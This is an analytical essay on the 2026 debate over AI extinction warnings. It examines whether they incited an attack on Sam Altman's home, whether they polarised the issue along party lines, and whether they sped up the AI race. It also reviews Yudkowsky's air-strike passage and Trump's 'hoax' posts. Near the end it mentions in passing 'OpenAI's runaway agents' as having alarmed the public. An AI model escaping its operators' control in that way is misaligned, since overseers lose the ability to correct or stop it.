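Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, without saying whose. Others pointed out that AI executives have predicted disaster too. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In a blog post after the attack, he wrote that he had underestimated the power of words, probably referring to an unflattering magazine profile, but he also called fear of AI "justified".

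OpenAI's staff disagreed. Chris Lehane, who runs its global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected publicly to lumping all critics together as "doomers", but softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks.

If the complaint describes the document accurately, fear of extinction was among Moreno-Gama's reasons. That is the best evidence that loud warnings cause violence, but it concerns one man. In the YouGov survey of October 2025, 53 per cent of American adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. That is about 140 million people, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone, so the belief alone explains very little about who turns violent. This shouldn't reassure the advocates much, because a warning that moves only one listener in a hundred million to violence could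 still get somebody killed.

Other attacks and threats had little to do with extinction. Three days before the fire at Altman's house, somebody shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of local officials being threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes police records of several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. One man, who had applied to Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened its employees' children over a supposed theft.

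The AI industry's own talk may also contribute to anti-tech extremism. Experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think people become desperate when they hear that AI is inevitable and will upend their lives. That message comes mostly from people selling AI, but an advocate who says everyone will die and nobody is listening could have the same effect.

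Counting threats by month and motive would help to separate these causes. In September 2026, Coxon's posts warning of extinction reached more people than any earlier such warning. If the warning itself drives people to violence, threats that mention extinction should have risen steeply that autumn, and threats over jobs or data centres much less.

### The passage on air strikes

Critics who accuse Yudkowsky of incitement usually cite his 2023 article in *TIME*, where he asked governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In an episode recorded the week after the attack on Altman's house, Shapira recalled that the investor Marc Andreessen had cited the phrase in 2023 as proof that the movement had turned violent. Shapira's guest, the short seller Steven Balik, called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" for mentioning air strikes at all. The man who paid to debate Yudkowsky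 in May made a similar charge about the book's title.

Yudkowsky's fullest answer is a post he wrote after the attack, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He grants that every law rests on force, but says the force behind a working law comes from a few known sources and people can avoid it by learning the rules, whereas a firebomb can come from anyone at any time. He wants a treaty that would gather the expensive chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Air strikes would be used only if a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed. He says he spelled this out because states have stumbled into wars by not understanding what would provoke them, and he gives Hitler's misreading of British warnings over Poland as a possible example.

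He also answers the suspicion that anyone who truly expected extinction would have to condone violence. He argues that violence could not prevent extinction, because a ban has to hold everywhere. A superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity. He adds that attacks harm the cause, and he accuses some supporters of faster AI development of taunting his side to provoke such attacks for that reason.

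Yudkowsky is right about what his article says. He asked governments to enforce an agreement between states, and critics who quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters" leave out the agreement. American courts treat speech as incitement only when it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, and an essay about a treaty that doesn't exist falls far short of that standard. But readers had reason to find the article frightening. He rejects the invented quotation about "nuking" data centres, but the *TIME* article did say that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. In 2026 he accepted much the same risk, using North Korea as an example.

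The argument from futility also has a gap, because it works only on people who accept Yudkowsky's picture of the industry. He relies on it because it should persuade even readers who don't share his morals. But one commenter under the post pointed out that the attacker probably thought of Altman as part of what drives the race, and would not recognise himself in Yudkowsky's comparison with a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. Such a person also needs to hear the flat rule against violence. The Future of Life Institute's chief executive gave it on the day of the attack, when he said that violence of any kind has no place in the argument about AI (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026).

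Nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama acted on the article. The parts of his document that news organisations quoted are about extinction and company executives. A trial could settle more than the commentators can if it establishes what he read and when.

It is also less certain than Yudkowsky suggests that such attacks set a movement back. He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80 per cent confident that violent ones don't work but only 40 per cent confident that they backfire. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told CNN that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates look more credible. In April, PauseAI simply lost time. Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, told Fortune (2026) that she was travelling to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members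 of Congress, and was asked about a firebomb when she landed.

### Effective altruists, China and the "hoax"

After Coxon resigned in September, opponents of regulation began attacking the people giving the warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who sides with the advocates, wrote in his weekly newsletter that the main tactic was to attack anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists. He thought the aim was to create negative polarisation, in which people reject an idea because they dislike those who hold it. The attackers are right that effective altruist money built much of the field and that Humans First began with people from the Center for AI Safety. These facts help someone decide whom to trust, but they don't show whether a superintelligence would be safe.

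The accusation that advocates serve China is older than Coxon's resignation. In May Robert Wright wrote in "AI and the New McCarthyism" that a pro-AI lobby was smearing Bernie Sanders, Max Tegmark and the researcher David Krueger as China's stooges. In September Trump made a vaguer version of the charge, writing that Americans would "soon" find out that the people warning about AI were working for others who did not have the country's interests in mind, according to Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet': Trump advocates for AI amid 'doomsday' warnings*. He offered no evidence in the post. The charge would need evidence of payments or instructions from Beijing, because a shared opinion is not proof, and Beijing does not share the advocates' opinion in any case. It dismissed the American calls to slow down and reads them as an attempt to lock in the current US lead, according to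 the Financial Express column. It could still gain if only America slowed, which is a reason to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries.

Trump's post was one of six on 14 September. He called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax, compared it with "the Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his 2016 campaign, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. He described his opponents as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He also asked why the leaders of an industry would request regulation that could bankrupt them. That is a good question, which people who dismiss the warnings as marketing should also answer. Some venture capitalists answer that the market leaders want to preserve their lead.

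The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that by "hoax" the president meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Most advocates could debate that milder claim, unlike an accusation that they are traitors.

Two weeks later Trump invited the companies to the White House. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the plan "almost like a constitution", but the commitments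 are voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

Five weeks before an election, Trump hosted a meeting about a problem he had denied fifteen days earlier, though he had not adopted the advocates' policy. Wright told Shapira that the president was trying to avoid "getting run over by the doom train". Wright also expected the Federal Trade Commission's new investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic to give Republican candidates something to point to and then come to nothing.

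### Has the issue become partisan?

In YouGov's polls since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen sharply among liberals and hardly moved among conservatives. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the lawmakers who rushed to ask for briefings after Coxon's resignation were "especially but not exclusively Democrats". Greg Casar, who with Sanders introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, had come to take the danger seriously by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

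Voters are less divided about what to do. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that month that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI, even after his firm reminded them of the competition with China. Republican politicians are not united behind Trump either. Bannon appeared with Sanders at the September rally, and in May more than 60 of Trump's allies had asked for testing before release. Mowshowitz called Trump's choice of Jay Clayton as his new AI adviser "a great relief".

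It also isn't clear that the warnings caused the gap between liberals and conservatives. As the warnings grew louder, liberals became more worried, but conservatives didn't become less worried. Trump may be one reason for the change among liberals, many of whom would distrust any industry he championed. He has spent his second term promoting AI and appearing with its executives. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* emphasizes his millions of dollars in technology shares.

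An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would show one group a warning of extinction, a second group the same warning with Trump's reply, and a third group nothing. If the warning alone widened the gap between Republicans and Democrats, the advocates' message would be at fault. If the gap widened only with Trump's reply, campaigners would do better to find Republican messengers than to soften their warnings. Votes in Congress will be a harder test, because a law needs support from both parties in the Senate and the people in the September majorities gave up nothing by answering a poll.

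### Do the warnings speed up the race?

A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that whoever controls it might be very powerful. Some advocates worried about this long before the public paid attention. Years before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky told the science writer John Horgan that the best place to work on general AI would be an island project, because publishing the research brought the end of the world closer (Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). He was talking about technical results, but others applied the same reasoning to warnings and kept quiet.

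Arguing against Alexander, Pinker called it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race came from the circles that had warned about it. The history supports him. Musk and Altman described AI as a threat to humanity before they helped found OpenAI in 2015, and people who thought OpenAI was careless about safety left to start Anthropic. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in general AI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman likes to tease his critics and the remark did him no harm, so it deserves some caution, but he has first-hand knowledge of that decision.

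The history doesn't show how much later the technology would have come without the warnings. People who believe that superhuman AI is possible are more likely than others to fear it and more likely to build it, so the same people would be in both groups even if no warning had ever recruited anyone. Yudkowsky's argument about violence also applies here. If other companies would quickly have replaced any company that disappeared, then OpenAI and Anthropic did not speed things up very much by existing. But if their founders did make a large difference, the warnings that drew them in did more to speed up the race. Investors' memos and founders' letters from the 2010s would be better evidence than either side's recollections, particularly if they showed that people invested because somebody had described the danger.

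Governments can also take a warning about AI's power as a reason to pursue it. On 13 September, in the middle of the alarm, China's minister of state security called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out American models for their hacking abilities. Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that America must not lose to China. But both governments were competing over AI before Coxon said anything, and the minister was reacting to what the models could do, which China would have noticed anyway.

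The events of 2026 are the best evidence against the charge that warnings speed up the race. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slower pace within a week of Coxon's resignation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for voluntary slowdowns until the companies had shared safety standards. Robert O'Callahan, who worked at Google on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, resigned because he thought it was already moving too fast. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR. The warnings don't deserve all the credit, though, because the summer's break-ins had frightened people who ignored warnings. Wright gave most of the credit to OpenAI's runaway agents.

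A call to slow down does not necessarily slow AI development. Google announced Gemini 4 within weeks of the call, and in one day OpenAI published solutions to 90 of 500 leading open problems in mathematics. Competitors may not be free to agree on a slower pace. A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September claims that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, because their paying subscribers would get less for their money. The White House agreement did not include a request to slow down. Orders for chips, the size of training runs and the time between new models would show whether the companies have changed course since September. It would also be evidence of a change if a company postponed a training run it was ready to start and its rivals did not use the delay to overtake it.
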